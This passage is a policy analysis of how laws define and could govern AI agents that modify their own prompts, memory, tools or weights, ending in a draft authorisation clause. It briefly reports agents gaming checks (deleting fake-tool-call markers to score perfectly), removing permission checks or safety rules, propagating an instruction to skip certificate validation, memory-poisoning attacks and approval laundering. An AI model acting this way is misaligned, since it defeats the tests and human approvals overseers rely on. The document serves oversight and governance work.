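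A ban on every route would also stop agents from improving their own protections. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes EVOLVE, a system in which agents write small programs that check whether a planned action is safe. The agents store these programs, combine them with earlier ones and repair them when they fail. In a simulated household, EVOLVE detected the danger of putting a phone in a microwave and had the phone placed on a table instead. It also stopped a real robotic arm from swinging a knife.

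Yang and colleagues compared EVOLVE with four existing safety systems on three benchmarks, using four underlying models. They used the F1 score, which is high only if a system catches most unsafe actions and raises few false alarms. EVOLVE scored highest in all 12 combinations of benchmark and model, between 0.86 and 0.92. The other systems were much less consistent. ShieldAgent, for example, scored 0.83 on one benchmark and 0.18 on another.

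Most of this benefit doesn't seem to depend on lasting self-modification. When the researchers made EVOLVE use a fixed list of risks, its score on one benchmark fell from 0.91 to 0.64. When they let it write new tools but not retrieve or combine old ones, the score fell only to 0.89. A rule that let agents write safety checks but not keep them might therefore reduce accuracy only slightly, at least on that benchmark. Agents would repeat more work, though, because EVOLVE reused existing tools more than half the time on average.

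The safety tools had faults too. A language model that reviewed them found vulnerabilities in over 20% of new tools on average, and in half of those that GPT-4o wrote for smart home devices and similar equipment. A separate auditing agent greatly reduced these rates, for example from 44.78% to 8.20% among the programming tools written with DeepSeek. All of these figures depend on the reviewing model's judgement.

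## How existing laws define a modified AI system

Being able to read an agent's changes makes the agent safer only if someone retests it afterwards, and a law that requires retesting has to define which changes count. Lawmakers have mostly written such definitions for products that companies update, such as medical software and hiring tools. Some definitions depend on how a change affects the system's behaviour or purpose, some exempt changes that an assessor or regulator accepted in advance, and some depend on how much training the change took.

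### Measuring the effect

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Before releasing such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight.

Article 3(23) defines a "substantial modification" of an assessed system. As CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains, the change must come after the system is on the market, and the provider must not have foreseen or planned it in the initial assessment. It must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed. Under Article 43(4), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment. (CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and its series on the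 Act had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.)

The definition doesn't mention weights, so it can apply to all four routes. Suppose an assessed agent ranks job applicants and makes one of these changes, none of which the provider planned for:

| Route | What the agent does | Why the change would probably count |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Retrains itself on last year's hiring decisions and becomes less accurate for older applicants | Affects compliance on accuracy and bias |
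| Memory | Saves a note that people with career breaks leave early, and ranks them lower | Affects compliance on bias |
| Scaffold | Writes a tool that analyses video interviews | Adds a function with new risks |
| Ordered fine-tuning | Switches to a copy trained on staff appraisals and starts assessing employees for promotion | Alters the assessed purpose |

CERRE proposes that official guidance list the kinds of change that may matter. Its suggested list includes fine-tuning, external tools, agent scaffolding and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". Memory isn't on the list by name, although "additional data sources" comes close. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines.

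The difficult cases involve small changes. In one of CERRE's examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's settings screen to adjust the scoring weights of its hiring software and lower the shortlist cut-off. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same. In another example, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version, which is the same change an agent makes when it edits the model name in its settings file. CERRE doesn't give a firm answer in either case.

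An agent's notes may each be trivial but add up to a significant change over a year. CERRE suggests that the AI Office consider checking periodically whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would create extra work for companies.

Changing one component can also make another work less well. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set its alarm thresholds afterwards. The first vendor updates its system under a plan that the system's assessment covered. The alarms may then become less reliable, even though the alarm system has not changed. An agent that sends part of its work to a fine-tuned copy of itself could have the same problem, and a rule that required a separate assessment of each model might miss it.

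These provisions apply only to high-risk systems, which is their main limitation. A coding assistant normally isn't one, so they don't restrict how it rewrites itself. General-purpose agents have no initial assessment to compare a change against. Under Article 25, a person or company that gives such an agent a high-risk purpose becomes the provider of a high-risk system. But CERRE considers the article poorly suited to a purpose that emerges from the system's own behaviour. For example, an office assistant might start ranking applicants on its own as part of a broader task.

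The high-risk duties don't apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. For most systems that are on the market before the relevant date, the duties begin only if the systems later undergo "significant changes in their designs". (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

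That phrase could leave a large gap for self-modifying agents. Rewriting an agent's scaffold fairly clearly changes its design, but saving a note arguably doesn't. A company could put a hiring agent on the market in November 2027 and let it collect notes for years. Unless a court read "design" broadly, the agent might never become subject to the high-risk duties, however much its treatment of applicants changed.

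### Approving changes in advance

Under the European Union's AI Act, changes that a system makes by learning after it goes on sale don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and the conformity assessment covered them. *Recital 128* (2024), an explanatory passage in the Act, describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which fits an agent's memory quite well.

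A provider can't predict every note an agent will write, but it could specify in advance which kinds are allowed. It might, for instance, allow notes about where to find applicants' documents and prohibit notes about which applicants do well. It is unclear whether an assessor would accept such a plan. CERRE adds that the learning has to stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Providers can therefore choose a broader initial assessment to leave fewer changes to reassess later.

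The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this approach for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs fresh clearance or approval for a software change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance for AI devices recommends three parts:

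- The description of modifications lists the specific changes and explains whether software will make them automatically or people will make them.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change, the combined effect of all of them, and how the tests deal with the risks.

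The manufacturer of software that looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner and release the new version only if it finds at least 95% of the strokes in a fixed set of test images. If the new version finds 93%, the old one stays in use. If the manufacturer also wants the software to look for tumours, that is a new use, and the manufacturer has to go back to the FDA.

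The FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but the 2022 statute authorises the FDA to approve such plans.

Retraining a model is the obvious use for a plan, whether the manufacturer does it or orders it from a fine-tuning service. The plan's three parts would also work for a revised prompt or a new tool. The FDA's guidance allows for automatic changes, so it comes closer to covering self-modification than most of the other rules do. But the FDA expects a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. Nobody knew beforehand what edits the Darwin Gödel Machine would make to its scaffold, so its researchers could have described the tests in advance but not the modifications.

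### Measuring the training

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, and these come much closer to counting only changes to a model's weights. A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new one, with duties such as documenting its changes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

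The earlier example of a fine-tuning order shows how high this threshold is. The agent in that example ordered training on 10 million tokens for Qwen3 8B, which has about 8 billion weights. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 models on roughly 36 trillion tokens. With the Commission's formula of six operations per weight per token, the original training took

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times (3.6\times10^{13}) \approx 1.7\times10^{24}$$

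operations. A third of that is about $5.8\times10^{23}$. The agent's order takes at most

$$6 \times (8\times10^{9}) \times 10^{7} = 4.8\times10^{17}$$

operations, or about 1.2 million times less than the threshold. Because both runs involve the same number of weights, it is enough to compare the tokens. The agent would have to order training on 12 trillion tokens, at a cost of about $5.3 million instead of $4.40.

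For a model of this size, the Commission counts only the computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters (its weights). Changes to prompts, memory and scaffolds count as zero because they change text or code and update no weights. GEPA's prompt search, the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits and a switch to a stronger model would all count as zero, however much they improved the agent.

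For models trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations, the count also includes the computing used to generate non-public training examples, even if the developer discards most of them. If an agent writes 100 examples and trains on the best ten, all 100 count. But the count still concerns training the model, so a prompt search probably adds nothing here either.

The European Commission presents the one-third share as indicative, so a small modification with a large effect, such as the fine-tuning that caused emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, could in principle meet the basic test. But companies will probably rely on the number. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and gives the one-third share as the condition. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It accepts that few modifications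 currently reach the threshold and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking.

According to a footnote in the guidelines, whether the original provider or the customer of a fine-tuning service has modified the model depends on the case, and who controls the weights may be an important factor. If OpenAI trains a copy of its own model for a customer and keeps the weights, OpenAI may count as the modifier. The Commission also treats any further development by the original provider as part of the same model's lifecycle. The fine-tuned copy could then legally be the same model as the original, even though the agent ordered it because it would behave differently.

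### California and New York

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, had a much wider definition. It applied to "covered models", which at first meant models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care that neither these models nor any "covered model derivative" posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. There were four kinds of derivative:

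- an unmodified copy of the model;
- a copy with post-training modifications unrelated to fine-tuning;
- a copy fine-tuned with less than $3\times10^{25}$ operations;
- a copy combined with other software.

Under SB 1047, a large enough fine-tuning run that cost more than $10 million would have created a new covered model. For an original model that took $10^{26}$ operations, the size threshold is close to the Commission's one-third share. The Commission normally leaves modifications below its threshold alone, while SB 1047 would have kept the original developer partly responsible for them.

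Every agent built on a covered model would have been a derivative, because an agent is a model combined with other software. The definition applies equally whether the agent later changes its weights, notes or tools. It determines who is responsible for the agent, but it doesn't show when the agent has changed enough to need another test, because the agent is a derivative from its first day.

The bill's coverage also depended on the size of the original model. An agent running on Qwen3 8B would have been outside the bill no matter how it modified itself. Newsom similarly objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models could be just as dangerous as large ones.

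SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped the concept of a derivative. It covers "frontier models" trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. The developer has to publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. The law doesn't define that phrase, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides that a model has been substantially modified.

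A developer is free to count a new system prompt or scaffold as a modification, or to count only retraining. Either way, the duty applies when the developer deploys a version of its model, so a customer's agent that rewrites its own notes doesn't trigger it.

New York's RAISE Act now closely follows California's SB 53, after amendments aligned its definitions. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). It has the same weakness as SB 53 on self-modification, because its reporting duty also depends on a developer releasing a model.

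### The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act

Senator Hawley's bill, S. 2938, defines a system as "advanced" if its training took more than $10^{26}$ operations. The developer of an advanced system has a duty to disclose that goes well beyond the training. On request, the developer must hand over the system's code, training data, "model weights or other adjustable parameters", "interface engine or other implementation", and details of its training and design.

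An adapter is an adjustable parameter. A system prompt could count as one under a broad reading, since people adjust it to change the model's behaviour, but "implementation" seems to fit both prompts and scaffolds better. Memory is harder to disclose. The developer can describe how the memory feature works, but the notes an agent writes for a customer may exist only on the customer's machine.

The disclosure duty also applies only at deployment, which the bill defines as giving people outside the company access to the system. MIRI, a research institute that strongly supports the bill, criticises it in the commentary *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) for requiring no disclosure before training or internal use. An agent that modifies itself during internal use would therefore not trigger the duty. The bill also has no rule for when a system that changes after deployment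 needs another evaluation. It counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use as a developer but, like SB 53, leaves that phrase undefined.

The bill does describe self-modification directly in its definition of artificial superintelligence, which requires three characteristics at once:

1. The AI can enable a device or software to work autonomously and effectively for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives.
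2. It can enable them to match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
3. It can enable them to potentially modify or enhance their own functions independently, in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control.

The word "functions" covers changes made through prompts, memory, scaffolds or fine-tuning services. An agent that rewrites its permission checks might have the third characteristic, but it would not be a superintelligence without the other two. The definition, like Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, also includes AI that "can easily be modified" to qualify. The bill uses the definition to direct what the Department of Energy should study and doesn't ban any of this.

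One phrase in the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario is more useful for ordinary agents. The definition includes an AI system that "alters operational rules or safety constraints without authorization". This would cover an agent that edits its instruction file to remove a restriction without approval. It would not cover an agent whose notes about refunds gradually make it too generous, unless that agent also breaks a rule or departs from what its operators intended, which the bill lists separately.

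In March 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn, who sits on the committee responsible for the bill, became a cosponsor. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026), her support might be enough to get the bill considered in committee, but opposition from the AI industry could still stop it.

### Who makes the change

The table shows how each definition would treat a change through each route, if the agent made it and the law otherwise applied.

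| Definition | Weights | Prompts and memory | Scaffold | Ordered fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, substantial modification | If unplanned and it affects compliance or purpose | Same test | Same test | Same test |
| Commission guidelines | Normally only above a third of the original training | Counts as zero | Counts as zero | Normally only above a third |
| FDA plan | No new application if the plan covers it | Same, if specific enough to test | Same, if specific enough to test | Same as for weights |
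| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Still a derivative, or a new covered model if large enough | Still a derivative | Still a derivative | Same as for weights |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Depends on the developer's criteria, on release | Depends on the developer's criteria, on release | Depends on the developer's criteria, on release | Depends on the developer's criteria, on release |
| S. 2938 | Developer discloses on request | Prompts probably disclosed, customers' notes probably not | Developer probably discloses on request | Developer discloses what it holds |

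All these rules are written for changes that a person or company makes, or at least plans. Under the AI Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, but an AI agent can't be a provider. S. 2938 treats changes by the AI itself as a danger to test for, but its duties fall on people and companies.

If a hiring agent writes itself a tool for analysing video interviews, the responsible party could be the company that uses the agent, because it let the agent write tools, or the vendor, because it built an agent that can write them. A court would probably find one of them responsible, since software can't be held responsible, but the Act doesn't settle which.

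Even a clear answer wouldn't solve the problem of timing. A company that decides to modify its hiring software can get a new assessment before it uses the new version. If the agent makes the change itself, the new version may be ranking applicants within minutes, and the company may find out weeks later or not at all. CERRE notes that the AI Act doesn't appear to require anyone who modifies a system to tell the original provider, and that a provider serving many customers over the internet may find it impossible to monitor what they all do. The original provider does have to help a new provider with the assessment, and the Omnibus introduced fines for failing to do so, but this duty is of little use until someone notices that the agent has changed.

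## What a definition covering every route would have to say

Lawmakers can't require approval for changes that an agent makes to itself without specifying which changes they mean. The closest existing definition is the one Lin and colleagues use for self-evolving agents. It has three conditions: a signal of success guides the change, the change persists beyond the session, and humans don't approve each step. This definition covers every route because it applies wherever the agent stores the change.

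Lin and colleagues wrote this definition to decide which systems to include in their survey, and it would work poorly as a prohibition. Its condition about success excludes an agent that saves every interaction without selecting any, because nothing steers the agent towards better performance. But a collection of old cases can still mislead an agent, as the hand-written customer histories did in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

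The condition about approval is a bigger problem, because a company could escape the definition by having an employee click "approve" on every change without reading any. The definition also imposes no duties on anyone, and it classifies systems rather than individual changes, so it treats a saved preference and a deleted permission check the same if one agent makes both.

A law would need nine elements to cover every route. Each closes a gap but does some harm if lawmakers define it too broadly.

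### The whole agent

The law has to cover the model together with its instructions, memory, tools and program. If it left one of these out, an agent could make the same change through that part.

Checking the parts separately isn't enough either. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, reports a small experiment with an agent built on GPT-4.1 mini. Its self-description originally told it to be careful. Tallam edited this to make the agent quick and decisive, let it collect memories, and then restored the original description but left the memories in place. A second model scored how decisive the agent was. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the edited description and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration, so the share of the shift that remained was

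$$\frac{5.4-2.0}{7.0-2.0} = 0.68$$

The exact figure means little because it comes from only five tasks and one family of models. But an inspector who read only the self-description would have found the original text and wrongly concluded that the agent was back to normal.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sorts an agent's components by function rather than file type, which seems right for a law too. A limit on what the agent may delete has the same purpose whether it is written as a sentence or as code.

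A definition that covers "the whole agent" could become too broad and include everything the agent touches. A coding assistant edits its user's project, and comments in that project influence its later work. If the project were part of the agent, every bug fix would be self-modification. The definition should include the files that the program uses to run the agent and exclude the material the agent works on. Some files will be hard to classify, such as a project guide that people wrote for each other but that the agent also reads regularly.

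### Changes that last

The legal definition should exclude revisions that an agent discards when the task ends. Otherwise it would cover an assistant that rewrites a paragraph twice before showing it to anyone. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) also separates these temporary revisions from lasting changes.

A law that counted only changes outlasting the task would have a gap, though, because some tasks take months. An agent could rewrite its tools in the first week of a long job and use them until the end. A time limit solves this, for example by counting any change that outlasts either the task or 24 hours. This limit is so short that it would also cover a conversation someone leaves open over a weekend, so it only makes sense if the law is lenient about ordinary notes.

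### Changes made through others

The definition should require the agent to initiate or select the change, but not to carry it out. If the agent had to carry it out, the law wouldn't apply when an agent orders fine-tuning from a company or emails an employee to ask for a new tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that recursive self-improvement can also happen through people and automated evaluators.

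"Select" covers an agent that picks its next model from a list somebody else wrote. It could also cover advice. If a manager asks the assistant which model the team should use and follows its recommendation, the assistant has arguably selected its own replacement. The law can treat the manager's decision as authorisation, provided it meets the same standard as any other approval. A manager who compared the models would meet that standard, but one who forwarded the assistant's message to the IT department without reading it would not.

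### Copies and successors

An agent could train a new model, give it new notes and hand over its work. The old agent would not have changed, so a law about changes to "the agent" would not cover the replacement. The definition therefore has to include any copy or successor that takes over the work.

Successors can also inherit faults. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on Hyperagents, the system whose agents can edit their own improvement procedure. Some practice tasks used security certificates that no outside authority had vouched for. In response, the agent added a standing instruction to skip the check that a website is genuine. Its successors kept the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after more rounds on a clean set of tasks. Practice on tasks that penalised the fault removed it in the one run that tested this. A law that required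 tests only for the original agent, or only for the agent that first picked up the fault, would not have covered the later agents.

Limiting the definition to a handover of work that the agent initiates or selects would keep "successor" from meaning any model that an agent had helped to build. Under that broader meaning, every new version of Claude would count, because Claude writes most of Anthropic's code. So would the small models that agents trained in PostTrainBench, although those models were never going to replace the agents. The narrower definition might cover very little at the leading laboratories today. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation RAND, concludes that no disclosed system designs its own successors or sets its own research agenda.

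### How much a change has to matter

Most lasting changes are trivial, so the law should require authorisation only for material ones. It can define a change as material if it measurably alters the agent's behaviour, or if it affects any of a listed set of parts that the agent may not alter alone.

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a working version of the measurement. Their agent writes new rules for itself after a failure, but a separate program decides whether each rule stays:

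1. The program replays up to three sessions that failed and up to two in which something had worked, this time with the new rule in force.
2. It scores each session on several measures, from 0 to 1.
3. It keeps the rule only if the measure the rule was meant to improve rises by at least 0.05 in one failed session, and no measure falls by 0.05 or more in any session.
4. A further check replays the whole collection of past sessions with all the accepted rules together.

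When the program couldn't replay old sessions, it checked the next three for the same failure. This is a much weaker test because it can't detect other problems that a new rule causes. In the replays, the program rejected 383 proposed rules. Of these, 211 fixed the failure they were written for but made something else worse, so an agent that checked only for the original failure would have kept them.

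This check detects lost reliability. A law also meant to stop abilities from growing unnoticed would have to count some gains, such as a jump in the agent's ability to break into computers. If it counted every gain, a company would need permission for its agent to get better at ordinary tasks such as working with spreadsheets. The tests should therefore cover safety and dangerous abilities, but not ordinary skills.

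Tests can miss changes that matter, so some parts of the agent need protection regardless of its scores. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) defines self-modification as an agent altering the components that govern its own learning and decision-making. This would be too vague as a complete legal definition, since almost any note can affect a decision. But it suggests a short list of parts to protect: permissions, logs, tests and the rules for accepting updates. Such a list would have caught the agent that deleted the markers for fake tool calls and then scored perfectly.

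The model also belongs on the list. Nobody can read the difference between two sets of weights, and changing the model can improve an agent more than many rounds of editing its scaffold.

The list can also be too long. In the third cycle of the experiment in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement Under Human Governance*, the integrity checks treated certain files as unchangeable although they changed during normal operation. The cycle failed, and a person had to approve a new boundary before work could continue. An integrity check has to protect some files to be meaningful, but protecting every file produces false alarms like this one.

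### Adding small changes together

An agent can change a great deal without ever making a large change. Lin and colleagues calculate what happens if each version of an agent complies with safety rules 1% less often than the one before. After 50 versions, compliance has fallen to

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$$

of its original level, a loss of about 40%. Suppose the law tolerates a loss of two percentage points. If the operator compares each version with the previous one, no version ever fails. If the operator compares each with the last version that a person authorised, and compliance started at 100%, the loss is 1.99 points after two changes and 2.97 after three, so the third change needs approval.

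The starting point for comparison must change eventually, or an agent in use for five years would permanently exceed the limit. Resetting it at each authorisation is practical, but a company could then approve a small loss every month until the total exceeded the limit. Whoever approves a version should therefore see the original results next to the latest ones.

### What approval has to involve

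The law needs an exception for approved changes so that agents can still help repair their own software, but the law achieves very little if it counts any click as approval.

The person approving a change has to be able to see what it does. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares how existing agents ask for permission. Most permission prompts in real products show the raw command on one line, which is much less informative than a comparison of the old and new text or a plan of the whole job. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a command that runs a set-up script. The command looks routine, but a user who approves it also approves whatever code the script contains.

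A reviewer may need more than the full text of a change to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. In the earlier coding assistant example, dropping the payment tests from the checking routine would have looked sensible to anyone who read the note that the tests were unreliable. The reviewer also needed to know that the note was wrong. Test results would help because they don't depend on the agent's explanation.

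The same paper cites research on "approval laundering", in which the system executes something different from what the user approved. Pu and colleagues would require the running system to match the approved version, including the parts outside the weights. An operator could record a digital fingerprint of every relevant file at approval and later check that the files in use still match.

Past approvals shouldn't count as permission for future edits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep working rather than growing trust. But reviewers would soon stop being careful if every edit needed a careful review, so the law should require one only for material changes.

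### Notes and settings

A setting that the user chooses falls outside the definition because the agent didn't initiate it. Notes are harder to classify because even a factual one can mislead. "Payment tests are unreliable" looks harmless, but it led the assistant to ignore a real error, so an exception for factual notes would cover some of the most misleading ones. Exempting all memory would be worse, because an agent could save new instructions as notes. Yet if the operator had to run a full set of tests before the agent could remember that a user prefers metric units, the memory feature would be impractical.

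A workable compromise is to let notes take effect immediately and include them in a test at least once a month, but a bad note can then do damage for up to a month. Tallam argues that reviews should keep pace with the deepest part of the agent that is changing. For a customer service agent that learns from every conversation, this would probably mean testing every few days.

### Who has to comply

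An AI agent can't pay a fine, so the law needs to assign the duties to people and companies. The operator should have the main duty, since it holds the agent's files and can stop the agent. Many operators are small businesses that couldn't design a safety test, so the developer should supply the tests and the means of recording changes. A fine-tuning service sees orders that the operator may have overlooked, and it can report them to the operator.

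If the whole burden fell on developers, they would be responsible for notes stored on machines they can't see. If fine-tuning services had to vet every customer's purpose, they might refuse small customers. And if "operator" included everyone who runs an assistant at home, hobbyists could face penalties for not running tests. Lawmakers could limit the duty to commercial use.

A named person at the operator should be responsible for each approval. National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests financial regulation as a model, because financial regulators have long required firms to name supervisors for their automated systems. Pu and colleagues distinguish between which change caused an outcome and who must explain and remedy it. In court, that distinction could let an injured customer hold the operator responsible without first proving which of several hundred notes had caused the harm.

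### A draft clause

The following clause is an original synthesis of the nine elements. No legislature or organisation has proposed it.

> (1) An operator must not let an agent keep a material self-modification without human authorisation. (2) "Self-modification" means a change to an agent's model, instructions, memory, tools or program that the agent initiates or selects, directly or through others, and that outlasts the task or 24 hours. It includes the agent handing its work to a copy or successor. (3) A self-modification is material if it changes the model or any permission, monitoring, testing or update control, or if all changes since the last authorised version together move a registered test result beyond its margin. (4) Operators must test changes before use, except changes to notes and user preferences, which they must test monthly. (5) Authorisation counts only if a named person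 has examined the exact changes and test results and could have refused. (6) Developers must register tests and margins with the regulator, and fine-tuning services must give operators a record of every order.

The table compares the clause with two bans, neither of which has an exception for approval. The weights-only ban forbids an agent to change its own model's weights, and the other forbids an agent to make any lasting change to itself.

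| Case | Weights-only ban | Ban on any lasting change | Draft clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent saves a note that the user prefers metric units | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed, and part of the next monthly test |
| It rewrites its system prompt to explore databases before answering | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed after a test, unless a result moves beyond its margin |
| It edits a tool so that it can view part of a file | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed after a test, unless a result moves beyond its margin |
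| It switches to a stronger model | Allowed | Forbidden | Needs authorisation |
| It orders an adapter and sends its calls to the tuned copy | Unclear | Forbidden | Needs authorisation |
| It trains a successor and hands over its work | Allowed | Allowed if the old agent stays the same | Needs authorisation before the handover |
| It makes a hundred small edits to its memory | Allowed | Forbidden from the first edit | Allowed until a test shows that their combined effect exceeds a margin |
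| It removes a permission check, and a manager approves without reading | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden, because the approval doesn't count |
| The vendor pushes an update | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the agent didn't initiate or select it |

The weights-only ban does not clearly forbid any of these. The ban on any lasting change is too broad because it forbids an agent from saving a note about metric units, and too narrow because it may allow the agent to replace itself entirely.

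The clause has its own weak points. An agent could train a successor and keep it in reserve without anyone's approval, because the clause covers only the handover. A company that wanted its agent to switch between three models would have to test and authorise all three arrangements in advance. The vendor's update also complicates later tests, because a worse score could come from the update or from the agent's edits. The operator could find out which by testing the update on a clean copy of the last authorised version.

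### Too broad or too vague

This definition includes every agent that takes notes, which is one objection to it. For most notes the only consequence is a monthly test, but that test costs money, and some companies would switch off memory to avoid it.

The definition could also discourage useful research. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, warns that fear of runaway self-improvement may lead to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a disease. The author still supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development. The draft clause is compatible with that position because it allows any improvement that a person has properly examined. But in a laboratory where agents propose hundreds of changes a day, examining them could become the slowest step.

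The other common complaint is that "material" is vague. Registered tests with fixed margins make it much more precise than "substantial modification", but a number can be precise and still useless. If an agent passes a proportion $p$ of $n$ test cases, random variation between two independent runs has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p=0.9$ and 200 cases, this is three percentage points, so an unchanged agent would appear to move by more than two points about half the time. With 1,800 cases, the error falls to one point, and this false alarm happens in about one test in 20. If the tests were independent, an agent that had to pass 20 such tests would still set off at least one false alarm nearly two thirds of the time. A second run would clear most of these, at extra cost. Tayebati and colleagues replay at most five sessions per rule and accept that a result near their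 margin can be due to chance.

Someone also has to write good tests. Developers would have an incentive to register easy ones, and the regulator would need enough expertise to object. Chen and colleagues say the least developed area in their survey is measuring self-improvement well enough for governance. This part of the objection is correct for now, because most agents would have no suitable tests to register if a legislature passed the clause tomorrow.

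### Whether approval becomes a rubber stamp

Critics argued in discussion of the Global Call for AI Red Lines that a human in the loop who merely approves what the AI decides might barely slow down an intelligence explosion, especially at an aggressive company.

Evidence from ordinary agents supports the worry. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants wrote permission rules in advance. Under these rules, agents carried out 148 actions that went too far, 15 automatically and 133 after users approved them when the agent asked. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review contributed to the incident in 105 of 290 reports, and in 80 of them the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity,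 an AI search company, call approval fatigue a core vulnerability.

Approval gates can still help. When Lin and colleagues tried their 40 attacks on the assistant OpenClaw, its approval queue held every one as a proposal that needed the user's consent, whereas all 40 persisted in Hermes. The queue worked, but the result doesn't show that users would have rejected the proposals. Some of the attacks on Hermes produced tools that looked legitimate, and a busy user might well have accepted them.

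The best reply is to ask people for approval less often and give them more information when they are asked. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a human reviewer. The draft clause requires human approval only for material changes, and it gives the reviewer test results that the agent didn't write. The tests also provide some protection if the reviewer is careless, because the operator has to run them anyway.

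None of this proves that a reviewer has understood the change. A regulator could send operators a few changes with known faults and count how many they approve, much as companies send fake phishing emails to their staff. If an operator's reviewers approved most of the faulty changes, the regulator could stop recognising their approvals.

### Files that nobody can inspect

Agents keep their notes and tools on private machines, and no regulator can read them all. Even an inspector with full access would learn only part of what matters, because an agent's notes don't reliably show how it will behave.

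A law can have some effect without constant inspection. Tax authorities, for example, require records of sales and check only some of them. An operator could keep a dated history of its agent's files and test results for a regulator to request after an accident or in a random audit. The history would have to be stored where the agent can't edit it. It would also contain customers' private information, so Pu and colleagues want any privacy assessment to cover access to such logs.

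This would work reasonably well for companies with something to lose, but it would do little to stop someone who runs an open model on a home computer and wants to hide what it does. A weights-only ban has the same problem, because that person could also retrain the model without anyone noticing. Enforcement problems therefore lower what we can expect from either law, but they hardly justify preferring the narrow one.

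### Rules about ability instead

The most serious alternative is to drop the definition and regulate what agents can do, however they became able to do it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) notes that several leading developers' safety policies address autonomous AI improvement, and that British and American government bodies evaluate the relevant abilities. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that by late 2026 Anthropic had disclosed that it might soon meet its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

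In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to shift resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also say intervention should target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. The draft clause fails that test because it covers an office assistant as well as an agent that runs experiments at a laboratory. A legislature worried only about catastrophes should restrict the clause to agents with dangerous abilities or unusual access.

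A rule about ability can't fully replace the definition, because an assessment only shows what the agent could do on the day of the test. Someone has to decide when the agent has changed enough to need another assessment, and that requires a definition of change. The definition would matter much less if a regulator could test the running agent continuously, but nobody can yet do this for the many agents in ordinary use. Running a large set of tests after every saved note would cost more than most of those agents are worth.

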